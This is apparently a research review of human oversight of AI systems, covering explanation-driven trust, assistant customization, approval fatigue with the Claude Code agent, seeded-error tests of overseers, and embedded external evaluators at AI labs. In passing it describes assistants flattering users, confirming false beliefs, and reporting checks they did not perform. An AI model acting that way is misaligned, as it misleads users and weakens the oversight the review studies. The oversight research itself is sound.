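weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |system's answer − first estimate|

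The study treated the system's answer as 100% and measured what share of the distance from their first estimate to that answer people moved. The median share was 0.12 without an explanation and 0.33 with one (p = 0.003). At those medians, a nurse who started at 40% would move to about 47% without an explanation and 60% with one. But people's stated trust, confidence in their estimates and intention to use the system did not differ significantly.

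Panigutti and colleagues interpret the larger shift towards the system's answer as implicit trust. We can't tell from this experiment whether that change in reliance was good, because every prediction participants saw was correct. The system might persuade nurses just as well when it is wrong. Many participants complained that the screen contained too much information and confusing diagnostic codes, yet they still moved towards the system's answer. This fits the idea that people can take explanations as a sign that a system is competent.

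Users influenced the design only after this test. The new version starts with a plain sentence and shows more detail on request, with the codes last. Participants had also asked how reliable the predictions were. Knowing this might have helped them decide when to check, but the underlying system could not provide it. Ten members of the research team judged the new screen easier to use. No clinician tested it, so the experiment does not show how a co-designed explanation affects trust or the acceptance of wrong advice.

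Researchers in the UK first studied how clinicians misuse explanations. They asked 16 medical practitioners to think aloud while using a mock-up of an AI tool to decide whether to approve ten prescriptions. Some of the tool's recommendations were wrong. Participants often skipped the explanations because they expected to learn nothing new, found them too complex or felt that reading them got in the way of the task. Others read them but misapplied them.

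Eight other practitioners then sketched better designs in two online sessions of about two hours each. They wanted short summaries with more detail underneath, colours to draw attention to important facts, and control over the order and amount of information. Two wanted to see only factors with at least a 15% influence on the AI's reasoning. The researchers drew five principles from this work for helping users calibrate their trust: encourage engagement with explanations, challenge habitual responses, guide attention, add friction to slow users down, and support training and learning.

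Some of these principles conflict with what the practitioners asked for. Many of their requests were meant to save time, but friction slows people down. Hiding minor factors makes a screen easier to read, but one of those factors could be what reveals a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that letting users choose what they see could bias their judgement. They included wrong advice in the think-aloud sessions but did not compare how much of it people accepted under different designs. Nobody tested the sketches or the principles on new prescriptions.

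### Separating knowledge from persuasion

Researchers could test whether explanations inform people or only give them a reason to agree by comparing real explanations with sham ones, such as highlights on random facts. Participants would judge some advice with a real explanation, some with a sham one and some with none. If sham explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice as much as real ones did, people would probably be treating the real ones as a sign that the AI is competent. If only real explanations helped people reject wrong advice while still accepting right advice, people would be learning from their content.

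In a study of this question, half of the participants should have helped to develop the aid. Some of the aid's errors should come with a visibly flawed explanation and others with one that looks sound. Any careful reader could catch the visible flaws, so the errors with sound-looking explanations would show whether the participants who helped with development had knowledge that the explanation did not contain. If those participants know how the aid works, they should also be better than the rest at recognising explanations that only look sound.

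A study would need about 120 people who had helped design the aid and 120 who had not to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in their acceptance of wrong advice at the 5% significance level. This estimate assumes that acceptance varies as much as it did in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, and that participation reduces it by about as much as their warning did. If people who had not helped caught as many errors with explanations as the helpers caught without them, an organisation could use explanations to give all its users the same benefit without putting them on the design team.

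## Do people check an AI assistant less after shaping it themselves?

Users can take part in making an AI assistant without joining a design team. They can write standing instructions, have the assistant remember things about them, choose its tone and decide what it may do without asking. Nearly all of this happens after release, often for as long as they use the assistant. They might then check its answers less, because they think of it as their own or believe they have fixed its faults, but they might also check more skilfully, since each round of changes starts with something they noticed was wrong.

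### What users can change and what stays the same

An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a model that its provider trained and millions of people share. Standing instructions and memories are text given to the model along with each question.

| What the user sets | What it can change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Style, length, use of sources, readiness to disagree | What the model learned in training, and the provider's own rules |
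| Memory | Facts about the user that the model can draw on | How well the model reasons about them |
| Tone | How friendly or confident an answer sounds | In most cases, whether the answer is right |
| Permissions | Which actions the assistant takes without asking | How often it proposes a harmful one |

Some changes make answers more accurate. A user who tells an assistant to look up current prices will probably get fewer outdated ones. But users can't easily tell which behaviour comes from their settings and which from the provider. *I wanted it to feel more personal* describes the feeling of shaping an assistant whose behaviour the provider still largely controls as "pseudo-autonomy". One user quoted in the paper tried to stop an assistant from agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions".

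Users may check an assistant less after a change that only affects how its answers look, and so miss more errors. Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant 100 tax questions and it gets 10 wrong. She checks 60 of the answers, picked at random, and recognises every error she checks, so she misses about four. She then tells the assistant to cite the tax code and admit uncertainty. The answers look more careful, so she checks only 30 of the next 100, again at random. If the assistant is no more accurate than before, she now misses about seven errors. She would miss fewer than before only if her instructions cut the assistant's errors from 10 to fewer than six.

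### Why people customize, and why some trust the result more

*I wanted it to feel more personal*, published in July 2026, reports a survey of 169 people in the US and UK who had customized an assistant in a lasting way. Most used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, and 89% used it for practical help such as work tasks. They asked for simpler language, shorter answers, more humour, a warmer or colder manner, or a style like their own. About 70% later changed their first version, and 41% involved the assistant in the process, for example by asking it to improve the wording of its instructions.

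The researchers sorted people's written answers by theme and found that about 24% had customized their assistant to make it more trustworthy. These people told it to cite credible sources, say when it didn't know something, or check its answers two or three times. Some hoped this would spare them from constantly checking it themselves. Several felt more confident in the answers afterwards because they had set the tone, values, sources or limits. One estimated that their customized assistant was over 90% accurate.

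The researchers did not test that figure or any other assistant's accuracy. An assistant may report checking an answer three times without doing so, and a user who believes the report has less reason to check. The survey shows that some people customize their assistants so they can check less, but not whether they miss more errors as a result.

Another 19% found standard assistants too agreeable and wanted more criticism. They asked for blunt feedback, help spotting weak arguments, or a firm reminder when they fell behind on their goals. These users seem unlikely to accept everything they read, but an assistant that disagrees more often isn't necessarily right more often, and someone who has asked for correction may find it hard to dismiss a wrong one.

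Customizing an AI may also make people more lenient toward it. *I wanted it to feel more personal* cites a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues in which users who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. Lenient users may also look less carefully for later failures, although forgiving a failure is different from overlooking one.

A warmer tone could also make an assistant's answers worse. The same paper cites Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm made them less accurate and more likely to confirm users' mistaken beliefs. Telling an ordinary assistant to be friendly may do less harm, because it doesn't change the model's training.

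In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality for different tasks. Their trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 afterwards, while their trust in automation in general had averaged 3.57 before the study. This is weak evidence that adjusting the chatbot raised trust, because no group used it without adjusting it. People may also trust a particular chatbot they have just used more than they trust automation in general.

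### Does more work create more attachment?

The IKEA effect implies that effort makes people attached to what they make. If so, those who work hardest on an assistant should be the most inclined to overlook its faults. In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) provide early evidence on involvement over time. For three weeks, they followed 12 people with technical expertise who used a language model to write opening posts for social media threads explaining their subjects to the public. The model worked in several steps, from everyday examples to a draft, and users could see and edit the prompt (the model's instructions) at each step.

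Users needed about four of their ten sessions to become familiar with the system. After that, they could anticipate its outputs and rated it 12% more useful, mainly because editing the prompts helped them more. They edited to keep the output relevant, to steer the story and style, and to save time.

Being able to anticipate outputs should help people notice when something is wrong. But once the users were familiar with the system, their understanding of how it worked stopped changing, while their sense of ownership kept growing. Users who were more involved also felt a stronger sense of ownership. The study can't show whether ownership made anyone less critical, because it had no comparison group and an opening post has no single correct answer.

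In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) separated tailoring an app to its user from letting the user revise it, which customization normally combines. They recruited 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat more healthily or spend less time on screens. A language model built apps for 240 of them during the session, and the other 60 got a standard app. Everyone answered three questions about their interests and motivation, but the researchers passed the answers to the model for only half of the generated apps. Independently of this, half of the people with generated apps could ask for up to three revisions.

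| | Average sense of ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Generated from the goal and chosen features only | 2.88 |
| With revisions | 2.80 |
| With personal answers | 3.49 |
| With both | 3.16 |

Using people's answers increased how much ownership they felt (p = 0.022), but letting them request revisions had no detectable effect. People who requested more revisions felt less ownership (3.49 after one revision, 2.57 after three). Those with a poor first version probably asked for more revisions, so revising may not have lowered ownership. Each revision also rebuilt the whole app and could remove parts that people liked. The ownership comparison was exploratory, and Ahmed and colleagues did not correct for the many outcomes they compared.

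The result still counts against the idea that ownership comes simply from effort. The people who felt the most ownership had done no more work than those whose answers the researchers withheld. They apparently felt it because they recognized themselves in the app. If a sense of ownership makes people check less, a provider could reduce checking by personalizing an assistant automatically, without the user taking part.

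Other experiments found that more work did increase people's sense of ownership. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, had 29 people prompt a model to write short stories. One version of the screen made them hold down a button for up to a minute before they could submit a short prompt, and another made them move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. They could avoid this by writing 150 words. With both versions, people wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership of the stories than with the ordinary screen. Everyone used the ordinary screen first, however, so practice may explain part of the change.

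In a further experiment with 30 people, the screen also showed AI-written suggestions for expanding the prompt. Prompts became longer still, but people's sense of ownership did not increase. Perhaps people feel a result is theirs when they can find their own ideas in it, which would fit both Joshi and Vogel's findings and those of Ahmed and colleagues. Neither team tested whether people looked for errors.

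Working with an assistant may also affect how people see their own ability. *Authorship Drift* (2026) found that people's trust in a language model rose as they wrote with it, while their confidence in their own writing fell. It attributes this to the model's fluent output, which gives users frequent evidence of the model's competence and little of their own. Writers who have lost confidence may be less willing to overrule a suggestion, even if they don't feel that the assistant is theirs.

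### What randomized experiments have tested

No randomized study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied how much people customize an assistant, or how much effort they put into prompts, and then counted how many wrong answers they accept. The closest is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and an assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The study randomly assigned people to groups that could edit the plan, correct the assistant's actions, do both or do neither.

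In every group, people's trust in a plan matched its quality only about half the time. Depending on the task and group, it matched in 75% to 97% of cases for the three tasks with sound plans, but in only 3% to 27% for the three with flawed plans. Judging by these figures, people who could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the sound and the flawed ones. Letting people edit the plans did not reliably improve the match, and on one task it made the match worse.

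Editing raised the average quality of the worst plan, which had an obvious fault, from 2.0 to about 2.3, but lowered that of the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Correcting the assistant's actions was more useful on a task where it usually picked a trip that didn't match the request. About 5% of people who couldn't step in got the right result, compared with about 22% of those who could, so most people still got a wrong result even when they could correct it.

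In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants shaped one plan at a time and judged it immediately, using GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. We can therefore infer little from it about someone who has spent months adjusting a current assistant, but it does show that people can edit an AI's work and still trust it when it is wrong.

One reason may be that nobody told them whether they were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such feedback. People answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one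 with a record of being wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

Someone who adjusts an assistant until she likes its answers gets feedback only on whether she likes them, so using it longer may not teach her when to doubt it. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, which is a reason to be cautious about asking an assistant to be encouraging.

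General experience with AI doesn't seem to protect people from overreliance either. When Srinivasan and Thomason grouped participants by how often they used AI, overreliance ranged only from 27% to 30%. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves experienced with automated assistants trusted the assistant more, and their trust matched its results slightly less well (r = −0.20).

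### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

The best evidence on how people's supervision changes with experience comes from programmers, who get better feedback than most users because they can run the code and see whether it works. The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent that reads files, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each command or file change unless the user had changed this setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

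Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, where a turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

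Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision, from new users approving each action in advance to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits the most common reason for interrupting, which was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Others interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), or because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%).

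The interruption rates may make experienced users look more watchful than they are. A new user who refuses an action at the approval prompt has supervised the agent without interrupting it. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs, which offer more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a message from someone who knew little about the task led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. If the same figures held for new and experienced users of the agent, new users would interrupt 1 time per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. This is only a rough check, because expertise in a task is different from experience with the agent.

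People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions probably liked it more from the start than those who gave up on it. To show that individuals change, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time.

Automatic approval removes little oversight if people weren't reading the prompts anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor plant a clearly dangerous command in one approval prompt partway through a coding session with each of 1,053 paid professional testers. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

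The testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they might have read more carefully on a real project. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, because it published the result when it made an automated check the default. Even so, the test counted the errors that testers accepted, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

Users checked plans more carefully than single commands, and rejected 39% of the plans. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the agent will do in terms the user cares about, while a command may be one of hundreds. People may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they approved. Still, the figure is consistent with Anthropic's finding that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about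 how to do it.

When users shape an assistant by setting its permissions, they are often deciding to check it less. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Of all users, 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about commands. These users may still review the finished code, which the permission figures don't measure.

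Whether later review is enough depends on whether the action can be undone. A programmer can reverse a bad edit after a test fails, but she can't recall an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface for developers are irreversible. Watching and interrupting could therefore work for most actions, as long as users keep approval prompts for the few they can't undo.

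Knowing the subject seems to help people recover when the agent runs into trouble. In sessions where this happened, experts reached success that Anthropic could verify 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But an AI model rated users' expertise based partly on what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so some of the advantage may come from how Anthropic defined an expert.

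### Losing the ability to check

To check an assistant, users must be able to work out at least part of the answer themselves. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how reliance affects this ability. They had 132 people put six objects in order using logical clues. Everyone worked alone first. Some could then ask an AI to reveal the positions of one or three objects, for a small deduction in points. Finally, everyone worked alone again.

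People who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly on average, compared with 4.99 for people with similar starting scores who had never asked. The frequent askers also took longer, at 116 seconds per puzzle compared with 78. People who had asked less often did about as well as those who had never asked. Participants chose how often to ask, so the frequent askers may have differed in other ways, such as motivation.

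The effect of the AI also depended on people's starting scores. Among people who could get three positions revealed, those with lower starting scores asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for those with higher scores. The lower-scoring group also spent less of its time working alone, and so got less practice, yet its members were slightly more convinced that they had found a strategy.

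Nobody customized the AI in this experiment, and it was always right, so following it was never a mistake. The study is still relevant because people may use an assistant more if it suits them. Some people in the July 2026 survey said customizing their assistant made them want to use it more, and a few worried about becoming dependent on it. If more use weakens the skill they need to check it, they could miss more errors even if they check as often as before.

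### What would settle the question

An experiment would have to separate the effect of writing one's own settings from the effect of having an assistant that suits the user. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups. One group would customize an assistant over two weeks, another would get an assistant with instructions a program wrote from their survey answers, and the third would use the standard version. Researchers would then freeze the settings and give everyone new questions with prepared answers, some of them wrong. Each assistant would keep its own tone, but the content of the answers would be the same for everyone, so that no group had a more accurate assistant.

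The researchers would count the right and wrong answers people accepted, and record how often they opened a source or redid a calculation. If people who wrote their own instructions accepted more wrong answers than those with the program's instructions, writing the instructions would be the cause. If both groups accepted more wrong answers than people with the standard version, having an assistant that suits its user would be enough to cause overreliance. If the people who customized the assistant checked fewer answers but caught as many errors, they would have learned where to look. Telling half of each group the correct answers during the two weeks would show whether such learning depends on feedback.

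For coding agents, researchers could extend the test with dangerous commands. Half of the testers would set the agent's permissions themselves, and each of the others would get a copy of one of those setups. The dangerous command would have to be one that still required approval. If setting the permissions halved the share who rejected the command, from 13.6% to 6.8%, a study with about 310 testers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

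Anthropic's own records could also help show why people stop watching an agent. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and small teams, so an automated check reviews the agent's actions and the user no longer approves each one. People who joined just before and just after the change did not choose their starting mode, unlike the experienced users who had switched to automatic approval. If the later group interrupted the agent as often as the earlier group and left no more errors in their finished code, automatic approval would probably not be the reason people stop watching.

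## Should people who helped build a system oversee it?

Automated checks can help monitor an AI system, but most organisations still rely on a person to catch its mistakes. A hospital could ask a radiologist who helped develop its scan-reading aid to oversee it. She knows which scans it reads badly, but she may be attached to it, and its failures would reflect on her work. A radiologist from outside the project has no such stake in the aid but knows less about it.

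### What each kind of overseer might miss

Suppose the aid makes 50 errors in a month, 30 of kinds that came up during development and 20 of kinds the designers never considered. A builder catches 90% of the familiar errors but only 20% of the unforeseen ones, because she shares the design team's assumptions. An outsider catches half of each kind. If two people review every output, an error gets through only when both miss it. The table is based on the assumption that, within each kind of error, one person's misses are independent of the other's.

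| Who reviews the outputs | Familiar errors missed (of 30) | Unforeseen errors missed (of 20) | All errors missed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outsider | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| One builder | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Two builders | 0.3 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Two outsiders | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| A builder and an outsider | 1.5 | 8 | 9.5 |

With these numbers, a hospital that can afford only one reviewer should choose a builder. If it can afford two, it should add an outsider, because a second builder would mostly catch the same errors as the first.

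The builder's advantage also depends on how much she checks. If she trusts the aid so much that she checks only half of its outputs, she misses about 34 errors, more than the outsider. All these rates are invented, and no published study seems to have measured the real ones by giving builders and outsiders the same errors to find.

### What EU law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is named in the Act. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces,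 at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

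Neither article specifies whether someone who helped build a system may oversee it. Such a person should find the system's limits easier to understand. Staying aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since warnings about AI errors have had mixed results in experiments. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors an overseer must catch, so a company could keep thorough training records and still employ an overseer who misses half the errors.

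### The criticism that oversight gives false comfort

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it, and that official may get the blame when it fails.

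Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. An agency would therefore have to show that its chosen overseers catch errors, whether or not they had helped build the system.

Newer experiments give Green's criticism some support. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened CVs less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much. It also cites a study by Lu and Zhang in which people improved on an AI when it came with clear explanations, so oversight does not always fail.

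### A banker with the final say

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment to test how giving a person the final say affects financial advice and the customers who receive it. With a large German savings bank, they trained an AI to predict whether borrowers would default on personal loans. It used seven facts about each loan, such as its size and the borrower's income, and correctly predicted the outcome for about 73% of loans outside its training data.

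Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each from the same seven facts. For each loan, they recommended whether to invest, saw the AI's risk estimate, and then made a final recommendation. The researchers paid them for accuracy. The bankers had not helped develop the AI, so the experiment shows what overseers do but not how helping to develop a system affects them.

The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. On average, they were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). By the earlier formula for disagreements, these figures imply that the AI was right in about 55% of their disagreements. For every 100 recommendations, the bankers corrected about 13 of the AI's mistakes and made about 16 new ones. They had no information that the AI lacked. They also saw only its risk estimate,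 so they may not always have known they were overruling its recommendation.

Next, Yang and colleagues offered ten of the loans to customers who visited two of the bank's branches. Customers had €100 to invest in each loan and decided first without advice, then again after seeing it. The researchers paid some of them based on the outcome of one of their decisions. Of the 130 customers in the analysis, the researchers told 45 that the advice came from an AI and 42 that it came from a banker working with an AI. The other 43 got the same advice as the second group but heard only about the banker.

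On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers followed 79% of the advice when they knew a banker was involved and 68% when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 25) after adjustment for differences in the advice and the customers.

Customers followed the advice about as often when they heard only about the banker as when they heard about both the banker and the AI, so they don't seem to have reasoned that the two would be more accurate together. A further online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust in advice when a person was involved in giving it. The effect was larger for riskier loans, where a mistake is easier to make.

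Seven of the ten recommendations were right, so customers who followed more of them tended to do better. But if customers respond to the banker's presence, they will probably accept more wrong advice too. If they accept wrong advice at the same rates, 68% without a banker and 79% with one, the banker would have to remove about 14% of the wrong advice just to keep customers from following more of it than they would without her. In this experiment, the bankers' changes did not reduce the number of errors.

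This is close to the false comfort that Green warns about, although Green was writing about government agencies. A bank could truthfully advertise that the banker who checks the AI's advice helped to design the system. Customers might find that reassuring even if helping to design it made her no better at catching mistakes.

### Outsiders who work inside AI companies

AI companies face the same dilemma when they judge the risks of their own models. Their staff know the models best but have a stake in a favourable verdict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation", though OpenAI reviewed and approved what the assessors published. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside assessors often tested only the final version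 of a model, shortly before its release. They could not catch problems that arose during training or the company's internal use.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive this access. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also says evaluators need expertise in testing such models and should not own shares in the company.

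According to the Chinese news outlet IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can make METR remove certain categories of information.

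Developers can redact much of the evidence in an outside assessment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes an 11-week assessment in which METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

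That makes METR's independence more important, but not everyone accepts that METR is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably require auditors with such ties to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. People who know enough to test advanced models may often come from the same circles as those who build them, so stricter independence rules could leave fewer qualified evaluators.

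OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and doesn't let Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

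Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Restrictions on talking to staff may do the most harm, because they cut outsiders off from what the builders know. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or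 Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Outside checks of this kind may become more common. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its own programme as meeting its commitments under the accord. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

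Embedded evaluators don't help build the models, but they could acquire some of a builder's weaknesses. After months in the same office, they may come to share the staff's assumptions or find it awkward to criticise people they know. OpenAI's rules provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address financial and career interests more directly than familiarity.

### What outsiders found in a company's own risk report

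There is little published evidence on how well staff at AI companies check their own models' work. The dangerous-command test in Anthropic's approval study used paid outside testers, so it does not show how Anthropic's own programmers would perform. The closest evidence concerns how a company judged its model's abilities. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey about the model's use.

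In a review of that report, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the argument. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also found that people have difficulty giving well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

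In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR's outside reviewers noticed faults that Anthropic's own checks had missed. This is useful evidence for outside review, but it doesn't prove that METR found the faults because it was independent. Its staff are specialists whose task was to look for weaknesses, and a colleague from another team at Anthropic might also have spotted the miscounted answer. We also can't tell how many faults METR missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

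### Testing an overseer with seeded errors

An organisation can plant errors to find out how many an overseer misses. It mixes realistic but wrong outputs into her normal work and records which ones she rejects. It should remove any she approves before they can do harm. Overseers can know about the tests, as long as they cannot tell which outputs are planted.

Suppose an aid produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. An overseer who misses 50% of errors lets 25 through, and one who misses 30% lets 15 through. To compare two groups of overseers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the number of seeded errors that each group has to review is

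n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For miss rates of 50% and 30%, a test needs about 93 errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With only ten errors per group, an overseer who missed three might have been lucky.

The formula assumes that the results are independent, but results from the same reviewer are correlated because a careless reviewer will miss many errors. If each reviewer sees m errors and the correlation between results from the same reviewer is r, the number of errors needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group would need about 177 errors and 18 reviewers.

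Planting too many errors at once would also distort the test. If the organisation added 93 errors to the 1,000 outputs, the error rate would rise from 5% to about 13%, and overseers might become more suspicious than usual. With one planted error for every 100 real outputs, a group would have to review 9,300 outputs to complete the test. A group overseeing a busy hospital alert could do that, but an outside team that reviews two or three risk reports a year would have to combine results over many reviews.

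The test should also count the correct outputs that an overseer rejects. Suppose she misses half of the 50 errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the 950 correct outputs, or about 48. She could cut her miss rate to 30% just by becoming more suspicious of everything. If she were no better at telling correct outputs from errors, she would catch ten more errors but wrongly reject about 125 correct outputs, 77 more than before. That might be worthwhile for an aid that looks for cancer, but not for one that sorts routine letters.

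Seeded errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If an overseer catches 70% of the seeded errors and finds 35 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors (35 / 0.7), and she missed about 15. But this works only if the seeded errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. If there are 50 real errors and she catches only half of them, but still catches 70% of the seeded ones, the same calculation gives an estimate of about 11 missed errors when she actually missed 25.

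Designers who write the seeded errors will tend to choose kinds they already know about, which would inflate the scores of any overseer who worked with them. People outside the design team should therefore write some of the errors, and the organisation should report the results for each set separately. If builders do better only on the designers' errors, their advantage comes from already knowing about those kinds of error, and they may still need an outsider to oversee the system with them.

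### Three remedies and the evidence for each

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps people catch errors | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep designers out of the final test | Indirect: METR found faults in Anthropic's own risk report | A comparison of designers and outsiders on the same errors |
| Show participants the system's failures | Some: people who had seen an aid fail checked its advice more thoroughly | Clear proof that they followed less wrong advice |
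| Retest overseers over time | Indirect: people's vigilance often declines as they work | Evidence that retesting restores it |

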